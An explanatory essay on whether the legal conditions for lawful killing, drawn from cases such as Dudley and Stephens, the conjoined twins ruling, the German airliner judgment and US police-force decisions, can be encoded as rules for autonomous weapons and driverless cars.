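# Can legal standards for lethal force be translated into rules for autonomous weapons and vehicles?

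## When the law permits killing, and what a machine would need from it

The law forbids killing people but makes exceptions. A person may kill an attacker to save their own life, a police officer may shoot a gunman, and a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier. Legislators, judges and diplomats wrote the conditions for these exceptions for human beings, who would judge a situation as it unfolded and answer for that judgment afterwards. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers through city traffic, and some weapons select their own targets. Developers have to write or train the software for both before anyone knows which pedestrian or truck it will encounter. Whether the existing conditions can be translated into instructions for such machines depends on both law and engineering.

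### Three settings in which killing is lawful

A driverless car falls under the law of private emergencies, because a car company has no police powers and fights no war. That law offers two defences. Self-defence covers force against an attacker. Necessity covers harm to people or property that pose no such threat, when that harm was the only way to avoid a greater one. In 1974 a court accepted the necessity defence of a lorry driver who had damaged a stranger's property while avoiding a collision. Judges have been far more reluctant to accept it for killing. English judges refused it in 1884 to shipwrecked sailors who had killed a shipmate for food, and did not allow it for a killing until 2001, in the case of surgeons separating conjoined twins.

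Police officers may defend themselves like anyone else, and they also have powers specific to their job, such as making arrests. They may use lethal force under these powers only as a last resort. Generally, an officer may shoot someone only while that person poses a serious threat.

In armed conflict, by contrast, international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern how armies fight, lets a soldier kill an enemy soldier who is asleep or eating lunch. The permission depends on who the person is and applies even without an immediate threat. The law also limits attacks. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians as such. Proportionality in attack is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation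 that works to strengthen this law, sets out further protections in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Nobody may attack a fighter who is wounded, sick or surrendering, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so.

So a machine for police work would have to detect a threat, while a machine for war would have to detect whether a person belongs to an enemy force and whether that person has stopped being a lawful target. A camera cannot detect a threat or membership directly. Which set of conditions applies depends on whether an armed conflict exists, and a person has to supply that fact because no sensor can detect it.

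### Justification and excuse

A defendant can claim a justification or an excuse. A justification makes the act lawful. For example, a woman who kills a man because nothing else will stop him from stabbing her has done nothing legally wrong. An excuse leaves the act wrong but frees the person from blame. A common example is a bank clerk who hands over the bank's money at gunpoint. The clerk had no right to give the money away, but nobody could fairly have expected the clerk to refuse. Both defendants go free, so the distinction can seem to have no practical importance.

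Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse, on the theory that danger overwhelmed the defendant's will and left hardly any choice. That theory fits a sudden disaster, such as a sinking ship on which passengers push aside someone blocking the only ladder, but it doesn't fit a program, which feels no panic. The engineer responsible for the program worked at a desk, perhaps a year before the crash, with time to ask a lawyer. In 2005, Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command counted the lack of emotion as a strength of military robots: "They're not afraid" (quoted in *Warfare*, a 2026 encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons). The absence of fear may well make robots shoot better, but it also removes the basis for this kind of excuse.

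The law already allows some deliberate harm after calm reflection. A doctor may rely on necessity after weighing up a risky procedure for a patient unable to consent, and the surgeons in the twins case had expert evidence and a court's permission before they began. Programming a machine in advance to harm one person for the sake of others needs a justification, because an excuse like the clerk's would not make it lawful. Justifications also suit programming better, since they describe an act and circumstances that could recur, whereas the clerk's excuse depends on the pressure on one person at one moment.

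### Rules, standards and control programs

Lawmakers can write a condition as a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, or as a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule fixes its condition in advance, which makes it easy to apply but sometimes gives bad results. Fifty is too fast past a school on an icy morning, and arguably too slow on an empty road at 4 a.m. with a passenger bleeding on the back seat. A standard leaves the speed to the driver's judgement and can get both cases right if the driver judges well, but the driver may not learn what it required until a court has ruled.

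The law on killing consists mostly of standards. Force must be "reasonable" or "necessary", a danger must be "imminent", and civilian harm must not be "excessive". Nobody could list all the situations in advance, so the drafters left the judgement to whoever would be there. The ICRC argues that even the basic categories of combatant and military objective involve values and context, and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The organisation is campaigning for a treaty against some autonomous weapons, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the wording of the law supports its argument, and the word "entirely" allows that the categories might be partly reduced to a formula.

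A control program is the part of the software that turns sensor readings into commands, typically many times a second. To play a part in it, a legal provision has to supply four things:

- inputs that some instrument can measure;
- a condition that comes out true or false, or else a quantity to make as small as possible;
- an action to take;
- a place in an order of priority, for the moments when two provisions conflict.

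The speed limit supplies most of this. The inputs are the car's speed *v* and the limit *L*, which the car can take from a map or a road sign. The condition is *v* > *L*, and the action is to slow down until *v* ≤ *L*. The bare number leaves out the priority: may the car break the limit for two seconds to get clear of a lorry drifting into its lane? An engineer could handle this by giving up the yes-or-no test and having the car choose, among the manoeuvres *a* open to it, the one with the lowest cost:

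*C*(*a*) = *w*₁ × (probability of injury) + *w*₂ × (speed above the limit) + *w*₃ × (delay)

The weights *w* now settle the conflict, because they set how much extra risk of injury to accept in order to avoid one km/h of speeding. The speed limit doesn't determine these weights, so whoever picks them adds something to the law.

Many legal systems let a person use "reasonable" force against an attacker. That word would be much harder for an engineer to turn into a rule for a security robot.

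The word "reasonable" doesn't specify which inputs a rule should use, and the possible inputs are endless. A court might consider the attacker's size, a weapon or something that looked like one, the distance to the door, the lighting, or a threat made the week before. A robot could measure only some of these. The rule also needs a condition for using force. Courts usually ask how things looked to the defendant and what an ordinary person in that position would have done. The closest thing a robot has to a belief is a probability estimate, so the engineer needs a cut-off, such as a 90 per cent chance that the object is a knife, and "reasonable" doesn't provide one.

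The word "reasonable" also does not specify an action. Courts use it to judge what a person has already done, whereas a program has to generate the options (shout, back away, block, strike) and predict what each would lead to. Nor does the word specify priorities. Legal systems disagree about whether a person must retreat when retreat is safe, and "reasonable" does not establish how to rank the attacker's life against a small risk to a bystander. Even if an engineer filled all these gaps, the rules would cover only the cases that somebody had thought of, a limit that lawyers call open texture.

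Even a model trained on thousands of past judgements to learn what "reasonable" means would need inputs, and someone would still have to choose the score above which it triggers an action. In weapons, such a model also faces a legal obstacle. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it amounts to firing blind.

### Vehicles and weapons in late 2026

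An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that needs no person to steer or supervise it. The best-known fleet belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google, whose robotaxi service reached 14 American cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October the company opened the service to anyone with the app in three of them, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Data from the California regulator show 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that volume, even very rare traffic situations will occur.

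An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it in the policies of the US Department of Defense and the ICRC. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. Missile interceptors and landmines meet it, but a drone that merely locks on to a target chosen by a person does not. Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad because it includes weapons such as landmines. Narrower definitions also have problems. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

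A landmine already fits the four-part scheme. The input is pressure on a plate, the condition is a pressure threshold, and the action is to explode. There is only one rule, so no question of priority arises. But the mechanism makes no distinction between combatants and civilians, and a child can weigh enough to set it off.

Most autonomous weapons in service are defensive and used within tight limits. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent and almost always with a human watching who can intervene. *Warfare* gives the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome as examples, and notes that humans are far less able than the machines to monitor and react. It also compares these systems with driverless cars. Iron Dome locates an object by radar and then uses its speed and direction to determine whether to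 shoot it down, much as a car finds its lane and then has to determine what to do about a pedestrian. The underlying computer vision is much the same in military and civilian products, but their purposes differ, since a car that kills someone has failed at its task.

In Ukraine both sides have gone beyond defensive use. Around 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, probably the first people to die this way, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, gives evidence that no human was steering. The drone had a camera but no antenna, none of the half-dozen drones in its group was sending radio signals, and a small Nvidia computer on board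 held terrain images and code for recognising targets. An operator apparently sent it to the gas station, where it was to find the propane tanks by itself. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and so from one side of the war, though the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In November, a UN conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on such weapons, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

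On that account, the Zaporizhzhia drone had everything a control program needs: a camera image, a test for whether something looked like a propane tank, and a dive as the response. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Under the law, however, a gas station is a civilian object unless its use, purpose or location makes it a military objective, and even then the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to people nearby. Nothing in the published description suggests that the drone could test whether the station was a military objective or weigh that harm.

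### From a legal text to a machine's behaviour

No one chooses the final target when an autonomous weapon strikes, so people must make any legal judgement earlier. The ICRC concludes that an attack with such a weapon begins when a human activates it, though it acknowledges that views differ. On that view, the commander must assess at activation every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it stays active. For a car, the equivalent moment comes earlier, with the manufacturer. The ICRC also insists that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful and that machines can take over only technical tasks. Even then, someone has to translate the legal conditions into a target profile, an area and a time limit.

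The work falls into steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

1. Establish what courts and treaties hold about killing in an emergency, by the police and in war.
2. Draw a general rule from a small number of decided cases, which means choosing which of their facts mattered.
3. Encode the rule, that is, write it in a form that a computer can execute. Unavoidable crashes, ordinary traffic law and attacks in war each pose this problem differently.
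4. Decide what the machine should do when the facts are in doubt, for instance when its software puts the chance that a shape is a person at 60 per cent.
5. Compare how lawyers and engineers write and apply the same provision, and find out where their versions come apart.
6. Settle who has the authority to set the rule, and who checks that the machine follows it.

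## Court rulings on killing in an emergency

Emergency cases are easiest for judges when the only loss is property. In the American case *Ruiz v Forman*, a lorry driver successfully pleaded necessity in 1974 after damaging property but harming nobody. Almost any property is worth less than a life, so the court could compare the two harms with some confidence. Comparing one life with another is much harder, and few courts have had to rule on it.

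### Two killings at sea

In 1841 the *William Brown*, sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia, hit an iceberg 250 miles from land. The captain, the crew and about half the passengers got into two rowing boats, and the other 31 passengers went down with the ship. The larger boat leaked from the start. About a day later, in heavy rain and a rough sea with icebergs in view, its crew began throwing passengers overboard to lighten it. The Federal Judicial Center's case summary, *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, reports that sixteen passengers and no sailors died this way, though some accounts give fourteen. A passing ship picked up everyone left in the larger boat the next morning. Alexander Holmes was the only crew member the authorities could find in Philadelphia, so he alone stood trial. The charge was manslaughter.

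The report of *United States v. Holmes* records both sides' arguments. Holmes's lawyers argued that someone who honestly and reasonably believes that death is certain need not wait for proof, because a crew that waited until the boat sank would have nobody left to save. They also argued that the wreck had ended the sailors' contract and returned everyone aboard to a state of nature, so that Holmes "was no longer a sailor, but a drowning man". The prosecution replied that the danger had not been immediate enough, and that seamen are paid to face danger on the passengers' behalf.

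Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that necessity can make a killing lawful. If two people who owe each other no special duty struggle for the only means of safety, neither commits a crime by saving himself. But sailors have a duty to protect passengers, even after a shipwreck. The boat had to keep enough seamen to navigate it, or everyone would die. Any sailor beyond that number had no right to save himself by sacrificing a passenger. The sailors also had to satisfy a court that the necessity was real, not just that they believed it was. Otherwise the passengers, who might outnumber them ten to one, could claim the same right to throw sailors out.

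Baldwin added that when people can see the disaster coming and have time, those in equal positions should draw lots, and the others may use force on a loser who resists. The defence had objected that nobody draws lots at midnight in a sinking boat, and Baldwin accepted that a sudden danger might leave no time for it. The jury deliberated for about sixteen hours, reported once that it could not agree, and then convicted Holmes with a recommendation of mercy. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether the sailors' duty or the failure to draw lots mattered more to them. Baldwin sentenced Holmes to six months in prison and a $20 fine, and the government later remitted the penalty.

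The English case involved only crew, four men from a yacht whom a storm left in an open boat in 1884, 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope, with two tins of turnips. They caught a turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth. On the twentieth day Thomas Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed Richard Parker, a boy of about seventeen who lay helpless from hunger and from drinking seawater. The fourth man, Brooks, had opposed the killing and refused Dudley's proposal to draw lots, and nobody had asked Parker. All three men fed on the body until a passing ship rescued them four days later.

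The jury's findings, reprinted in an edited version of the judgment, *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, supported the defence on almost every point of fact. The jury found that without the food the men would probably have died within those four days, that Parker would probably have died before them, and that no ship was in sight. But it also found no greater need to kill Parker than any of the others. It left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder.

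Five judges decided *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* in the England and Wales High Court, and Lord Coleridge gave their judgment. The best authority on Dudley's side was Francis Bacon, who had written that a drowning man may push another off a plank to save himself. Coleridge replied that Bacon cited no authority for this, and that older writers allowed a private person to kill only in self-defence. Parker had threatened nobody. Coleridge also argued that a ship might have come the next day, making the killing unnecessary, or never, making it useless. That argument is weak because it leaves out what happened. A ship came on the fourth day after the killing, just late enough for the food to matter.

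Coleridge's other argument has lasted better. He asked who is to judge such a necessity and how anyone can measure one life against another. "Is it to be strength, or intellect, or what?" The defence would leave the decision to the person who gained from it, and in this case the men had picked the weakest. The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison. Coleridge agreed with the result in *Holmes*, but he called the drawing of lots a "somewhat strange ground" for it. This was unfair to Baldwin, who relied mainly on the sailors' duty.

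### A rope ladder and a pair of twins

Lawyers often discuss an incident from the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster alongside these two cases. The ferry capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. At the coroner's inquest that October, an army corporal testified that he and dozens of others were in the water near the foot of a rope ladder, in danger of drowning. A young man, unable to move because of cold or fear, had blocked the ladder for at least ten minutes. The corporal told people to push him off. Nobody saw the man again, and many others climbed to safety. The incident is not a precedent, because no court has ruled on it and an inquest establishes how people died without deciding guilt.

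The ladder incident entered the law reports when Lord Justice Brooke retold it in the Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001). He cited John Smith, a professor of criminal law, who thought a judge could easily distinguish it from the killing in Dudley's boat. Smith reasoned that nobody had to choose a victim, because the man's own position on the ladder had singled him out. Unlike Parker, the man was also stopping others from going where they had a right and an urgent need to go.

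The twins' case, decided in September 2000, raised the same two points. Jodie and Mary, as the court called them, were joined at the lower abdomen. Mary's heart and lungs could not sustain her, and she lived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Doctors at their Manchester hospital expected the strain to kill both girls within three to six months, or perhaps a little later. Separating the twins would mean cutting the artery, and Mary would die within minutes. The Manchester doctors put Jodie's risk of dying in a planned separation at 6 per cent, the source of the often-quoted 94 per cent survival figure. Specialists at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, thought the risk was 1 or 2 per cent. If the surgeons waited for a crisis, her risk would rise to about 60 per cent. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent, and the hospital asked the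 courts whether it could lawfully operate.

The first judge allowed the operation by treating it as withdrawing Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may sometimes withdraw feeding. The three appeal judges rejected this reasoning because cutting into Mary's body was plainly a positive act, but they still allowed the operation for different reasons.

Lord Justice Ward held that the doctors owed a duty to each girl and could not fulfil one duty without breaching the other, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence, because Mary, through no fault of her own, was killing Jodie "as surely as a slow drip of poison". Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, using a test from the Victorian judge James Stephen. Under that test, the act must avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and inflict no evil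 disproportionate to the one avoided. Brooke did not think the test required a sudden emergency. Lord Justice Robert Walker stressed that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie and not to kill Mary.

Brooke also had an answer to Coleridge's question about who chooses. Mary, he wrote, was "self-designated for a very early death". Ward worried that others would stretch the ruling, and limited it to cases that meet three conditions:

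- it is impossible to save X without causing the death of Y;
- Y, simply by staying alive, will inevitably cause X's death within a short time;
- X can live independently, and Y cannot, whatever medicine does.

Parker's case fails this test because his survival endangered nobody. The man on the ladder probably fails too, because he might have lived for decades if someone had persuaded him to climb. So the judgment that did most to bring the ladder case into legal argument would not clearly protect the corporal.

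### The hijacked airliner

Brooke added his own example of an aircraft with people aboard but no pilot, out of control, short of fuel and heading for a crowded town. He thought the same reasoning would allow someone to bring it down on waste ground, because the people inside were "destined to die" in any event. In 2006 the German constitutional court rejected a very similar argument.

Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. Six people who flew often complained that this let the state kill the victims of a crime.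 The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the power down on two grounds.

One ground was that the federation lacked the power to make such a law. As the judges then read the constitution, it could send soldiers to help in a disaster, but not with military weapons. The other ground was the right to life together with human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked plane can neither escape nor influence what happens, and the judges held that the state treats them as mere objects if it shoots them down to save people on the ground.

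The judges rejected the arguments of the Act's supporters. They called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". Supporters also argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges answered that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that nobody could reliably know how long the passengers had left. They said that calling the passengers part of the weapon denied that they were people. They accepted that the state has a duty to protect those on the ground, but only by means that the constitution permits. The judges left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves when an attack aims to destroy the state itself, since the Act dealt with lesser attacks.

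Associations of pilots and cabin crew had told the judges that nobody outside the plane would know much about what was happening on board. A fighter can only get so close to the plane, messages from the cabin reach the ground through several people, and the situation can change in seconds. The man over Frankfurt turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once he got what he had asked for. The judges found it inconceivable to kill innocent people under a statute, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that the uncertainty strengthened their objection but wasn't the basis of it, so they would have struck down the Act even if perfect information had been available.

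The dignity objection did not apply to aircraft with nobody aboard, or with only attackers aboard, who could save themselves at any moment by turning away. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled only on what a legislature may authorise beforehand, and declined to say whether a person who shot down an airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime. Because it concerns decisions made in advance, the judgment is closer to the programming of a machine than the sea cases are, although a carmaker does not have a state's duties.

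### The cases compared

*Ruiz* had no human victim, so the table leaves it out.

| Case | Was the victim a source of the danger? | Already doomed? | Owed a duty by the killer? | Chosen by the killer? | Did a public authority approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Holmes* | Only by adding weight, like everyone aboard | The crew thought so, but a ship came | Yes, as a passenger | Yes | No, only the ship's mate | Manslaughter |
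| *Dudley and Stephens* | No | Probably | The judges relied on no special duty | Yes | No | Murder |
| *Herald* | Yes, by blocking the ladder | Unknown | None on record | No, his position singled him out | No | No ruling |
| *Re A* | Yes, through the shared artery | Yes, within months | Yes, as a patient | No, her condition singled her out | Yes, a court did beforehand | Lawful |
| German airliner | No, the hijackers were | Perhaps, but irrelevant in law | Yes, by the state | No individual choice, everyone aboard would die | Yes, parliament did, but the court overruled it | Power void |

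It was unlawful to kill Parker even though he was close to death, and to kill airline passengers even though an Act of parliament allowed it. Mary's case had nearly every feature that might justify a killing: she was a danger to her sister, she was dying, nobody had chosen her as the victim, and a court had heard the evidence. Since hers is the only lawful killing in the table, nobody can tell which of these features a later court would require, which makes it very hard to draw a general rule from the cases.

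### Why judges do not simply count lives

The number of survivors does not explain these results. Take the simplest case, where someone considers killing one person to save *n* others. Let *s* be the victim's chance of surviving if nobody acts, *q* the others' chance of dying if nobody acts, and *r* their chance of dying even after the killing. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors will kill when

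*n*(*q* − *r*) > *s*

For the twins, *n* is 1. In the long run *q* is close to 1 and *s* is close to 0, and the Manchester doctors put *r* at 0.06, so the left side is about 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. There are no such figures for the yacht, but *q* = 0.9, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.05 would fit the jury's findings, and they make the left side 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, against 0.05 on the right. The judges sentenced Dudley to death, although on these guesses he had a better case than the surgeons.

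Part of the reason is distrust of the person who weighs the lives lost against the lives saved. Dudley and Stephens stood to gain from the killing. Stephen feared that people would be too ready to claim exceptions that suited them, and Baldwin demanded proof for much the same reason. This objection applied little to the twins' surgeons, who had nothing to gain and presented their evidence to a court before operating.

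The other objections are called "incommensurability", which roughly means that lives cannot be weighed against each other. Lawyers and philosophers use the word for three different claims.

The most literal claim is that lives have no common measure. George Christie, an American legal scholar, illustrates this with property, arguing that nobody can establish whether a van Gogh is worth more than a Bible that a religious family has handed down for generations. If lives are like that, the formula above is meaningless, because it adds them together. Judges say that all lives have equal value, but this doesn't by itself justify counting each life as one and concluding that three lives are worth three times as much as one. Equality may only mean that each person has the same claim not to be killed.

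A more modest claim is that the people who must decide do not have enough information. They would need *q*, *r* and *s*, but in a lifeboat or a defence ministry they can only guess at them. Better instruments would help with this, though less with the effects of the rule itself. The prosecutor in *Holmes* warned that an acquittal would put the passengers of a thousand ships at the mercy of their crews. The English legal scholar Ian Dennis similarly argues that when any law is broken, the bad example and the loss of trust are real harms, but very hard to weigh against the lives saved on one occasion.

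The strongest claim is that people have rights that nobody may trade, even with a perfect measure and perfect information. Only this claim fully explains the airliner judgment. Justice Bertha Wilson of the Canadian Supreme Court took a similar view in a 1984 smuggling case. She wrote that a court could not justify breaking the law by a "mere utilitarian calculation" of lives saved, and that a killing like Dudley's might at most be excused. The Court of Appeal borrowed her idea that a conflict of legal duties can justify an act, but did not accept that such a conflict could never justify a killing.

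Christie points out that bystanders may lawfully help with a justified act, and nobody may use force to stop it. If the law justified killing one person to save five, the victim's mother would commit an offence by fighting off the killer. Baldwin accepted something like this for the loser of a lottery, but most people would find it hard to accept for someone a stranger had picked out.

### The lesser-evil reply

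Many philosophers think the lawyers are being irrational. John Harris argued in 1975 that if the law exists to protect lives and cannot protect all of them, it should at least let people save as many as possible. He extended the argument to an imaginary lottery in which doctors kill a healthy person chosen at random and use the organs to save two or more patients.

American law gives this view some support. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, contains a "choice of evils" defence for someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater harm than the one the law seeks to prevent. The scholar Paul Robinson defends this understanding of necessity. Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal lawyer whom Brooke quoted at length, objects that the code does not require an imminent threat, so people could try to justify all kinds of conduct by their overall benefits. But he also thinks society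 has a strong interest in saving the greater number when the choice is urgent, and he regards the rope ladder as one of the clearer cases. Most lawyers remain reluctant to apply the defence to killing.

Harris's argument is fairly strong against the claim that lives have no common measure, because a person can prefer five survivors to one without a theory of what each life is worth. It is weaker against objections based on rights, because Harris assumes that the law's purpose is to produce as many survivors as possible, which the German judges denied. Some philosophers look for a compromise. Michael Moore, for example, holds that a person may not torture one victim to save two people, but may do so to save a thousand. His view requires a threshold somewhere between the two numbers, and it is hard to see how a court would find it. The German judges set no threshold, even though a hijacked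 airliner could kill thousands.

Some choices between lives do not involve attacking one person to rescue another. Glanville Williams, another English criminal lawyer, imagined a pilot whose engine fails and who can come down in a street with a few pedestrians or in a crowded stadium. Williams thought choosing the street was praiseworthy, because the pilot wants nobody dead and is bound to kill someone either way. The captain of an Australian warship faced a harder choice in peacetime, and no court ever ruled on his decision. When fire broke out in the engine room, he had the room sealed and flooded with inert gas, which saved the ship and the rest of the crew but meant certain death for anyone still alive inside.

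## Court rulings on lethal force by police and soldiers

Courts have far more experience with killings by police officers and soldiers than with killings in lifeboats, and their tests are more detailed. In the United States, the test for police comes from the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable seizures of people. Stopping a suspect by shooting them counts as a seizure, so judges must decide when it is reasonable.

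### A burglar at a fence

On the night of 3 October 1974, Elton Hymon, a police officer in Memphis, went behind a house where a neighbour had heard breaking glass. Edward Garner, a 15-year-old who had taken a purse and ten dollars from the house, ran across the yard and stopped at a six-foot fence. Hymon shone a torch on him, saw no weapon and was "reasonably sure" that he was unarmed. He called out "police, halt". When Garner started to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head to prevent his escape.

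Tennessee law let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled. It followed an old common-law rule that an officer could kill any fleeing felon, meaning a person suspected of a serious crime, if nothing else would stop him. Garner's father sued, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). Six of the nine judges held that an officer may not shoot an unarmed suspect who poses no danger. To use deadly force against someone who is running away, an officer must meet three conditions:

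- The officer has probable cause (solid grounds, short of proof) to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm. Threatening the officer with a weapon would be enough, and so would having committed a violent crime.
- Nothing less will prevent the escape.
- The officer has given a warning, where that is feasible.

The old rule can be hard to apply, even though a yes-or-no test for a felony looks easier to program. The judges pointed out that whether a crime is a felony can depend on the value of the stolen goods or on whether the thief has a previous conviction, and an officer in a dark yard knows neither. They also thought the reasons for the rule no longer held. It dated from a time when almost every felony carried the death penalty and officers had no handguns, so they rarely killed anyone except in a hand-to-hand struggle.

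The majority and the dissent used the same government statistics to argue about how dangerous burglars are. The majority noted that only 3.8 per cent of burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violent crime. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, replied that burglars committed three-fifths of all rapes in the home. Both figures can be right, but an officer facing a burglar needs the first, because it gives the chance that a burglar will turn violent. An engineer designing a threat score could easily use the second by mistake. The majority didn't say what percentage would have justified shooting.

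O'Connor also complained that the ruling gave police no guidance on which objects count as weapons, "from guns to knives to baseball bats to rope". The majority wrote that Hymon could see Garner's hands, but O'Connor quoted his testimony that one hand was out of sight and he had no idea what was in it.

### Reasonable force and a car chase

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the test for all force, "deadly or not", that police use during an arrest or a stop. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw the queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car, though nothing had happened in the shop. The friend explained about the diabetes, but the officers who came as backup handcuffed Graham, threw him headfirst into a police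 car and refused to let him have juice. Graham suffered a broken foot and an injured shoulder.

The judges held that a court must ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without the benefit of hindsight. It should consider, among other things, how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. The judges did not specify how much weight each factor should have. They also repeated a statement from an earlier case that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application".

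That statement concerns how courts review force after the event. It doesn't rule out a workable rule for a particular machine, because such a rule could be stricter than the Constitution requires. Police departments already write stricter rules for their officers. By the time *Garner* was decided, the FBI and the New York police both forbade shooting except to prevent death or grievous injury, although many states still allowed officers to shoot any fleeing felon.

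The lower courts in *Graham* had asked whether officers acted "maliciously and sadistically", but the Supreme Court ruled that motives are irrelevant, so a program's lack of motives doesn't prevent the test from being applied to it. The ruling also requires courts to make allowance for officers who have to decide in a split second. That allowance is hard to apply to a machine, because engineers set its firing threshold in advance.

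In March 2001 a deputy in Georgia clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Harris fled, mostly on two-lane roads, at more than 85. After six minutes and nearly ten miles, Deputy Timothy Scott rammed him from behind. Harris's car ran off the road and overturned, and the crash left him quadriplegic. He argued that *Garner* set fixed preconditions for any use of deadly force: an immediate threat, necessity, and a warning where feasible. That reading would appeal to a programmer because it makes the law a checklist.

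Eight of the nine judges rejected it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scott v. Harris* (2007). *Garner*, they held, "did not establish a magical on/off switch", and courts still had to "slosh" through the facts of each case. Unlike the judges in the sea cases, they were willing to count lives. They compared a smaller chance of killing many bystanders with a larger chance of killing one driver, and they also considered fault, since Harris had chosen to flee and the bystanders had chosen nothing. Their reasoning roughly fits a formula, in which ramming is reasonable when

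*n* × *p* > *k* × *d*

Here *n* is the number of bystanders, *p* is each one's chance of death or serious injury if the chase goes on, and *d* is the driver's chance if the police ram the car. The weight *k* is below 1 because the driver is at fault. With invented values of *n* = 12, *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.5, the left side is 0.24, so ramming passes the test only if *k* is below 0.48, meaning that the driver's safety counts less than half as much as a bystander's. The judges conceded that there was "no obvious way to quantify the risks", and they didn't put a number on fault either.

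Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, saw much less danger in the same police video. It was almost 11 p.m., no pedestrians were visible, Harris generally used his turn signals, and the cars he passed had probably pulled over because of the sirens. If *p* is 0.005, *k* has to be below 0.12. All nine justices had seen the recording, so a better camera would not have settled the disagreement.

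The majority declined to read *Garner* as a fixed rule, but then stated something close to one. It held that police who try to end a dangerous high-speed chase that threatens innocent bystanders do not violate the Fourth Amendment, even if they put the driver at risk of death. Justice Stephen Breyer called this "too absolute", and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the majority on the understanding that it was not a mechanical rule. Even a mechanical rule would require someone to determine whether a chase was "dangerous".

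### Two seconds on a doorsill

On 28 April 2016, officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston over unpaid tolls. Felix told him to get out. Barnes started the engine instead, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later, with his head above the roof and no view of the inside, he fired the first of two shots. Barnes managed to stop the car before he died.

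The lower courts considered only those two seconds. Under their "moment-of-threat" rule, a shooting was lawful if the officer was in danger at the moment that led him to shoot. This officer was clinging to a moving car, so he was plainly in danger. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), holding that the inquiry "has no time limit" and that courts must consider any relevant earlier events.

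Whether a shooting is lawful can depend on what happened before it. In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), police shot a driver whose car had come almost to a standstill after hitting a patrol car. The shooting was lawful partly because he had spent the previous five minutes trying to outrun the police, sometimes at more than 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away. Earlier events can also help the suspect. For example, an officer who has just asked a driver for documents has an innocent explanation for why the driver is reaching into the glove compartment.

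The judges did not decide whether Felix's choice to jump onto the car counted against him, and they sent the case back to the lower courts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for himself and three others, stressed that an officer in that position has no safe option, because letting the driver go, chasing him, shooting at the tyres and holding on to the car all put someone at risk. He cited a newspaper's count of more than 500 bystanders killed in police chases between 2017 and 2022.

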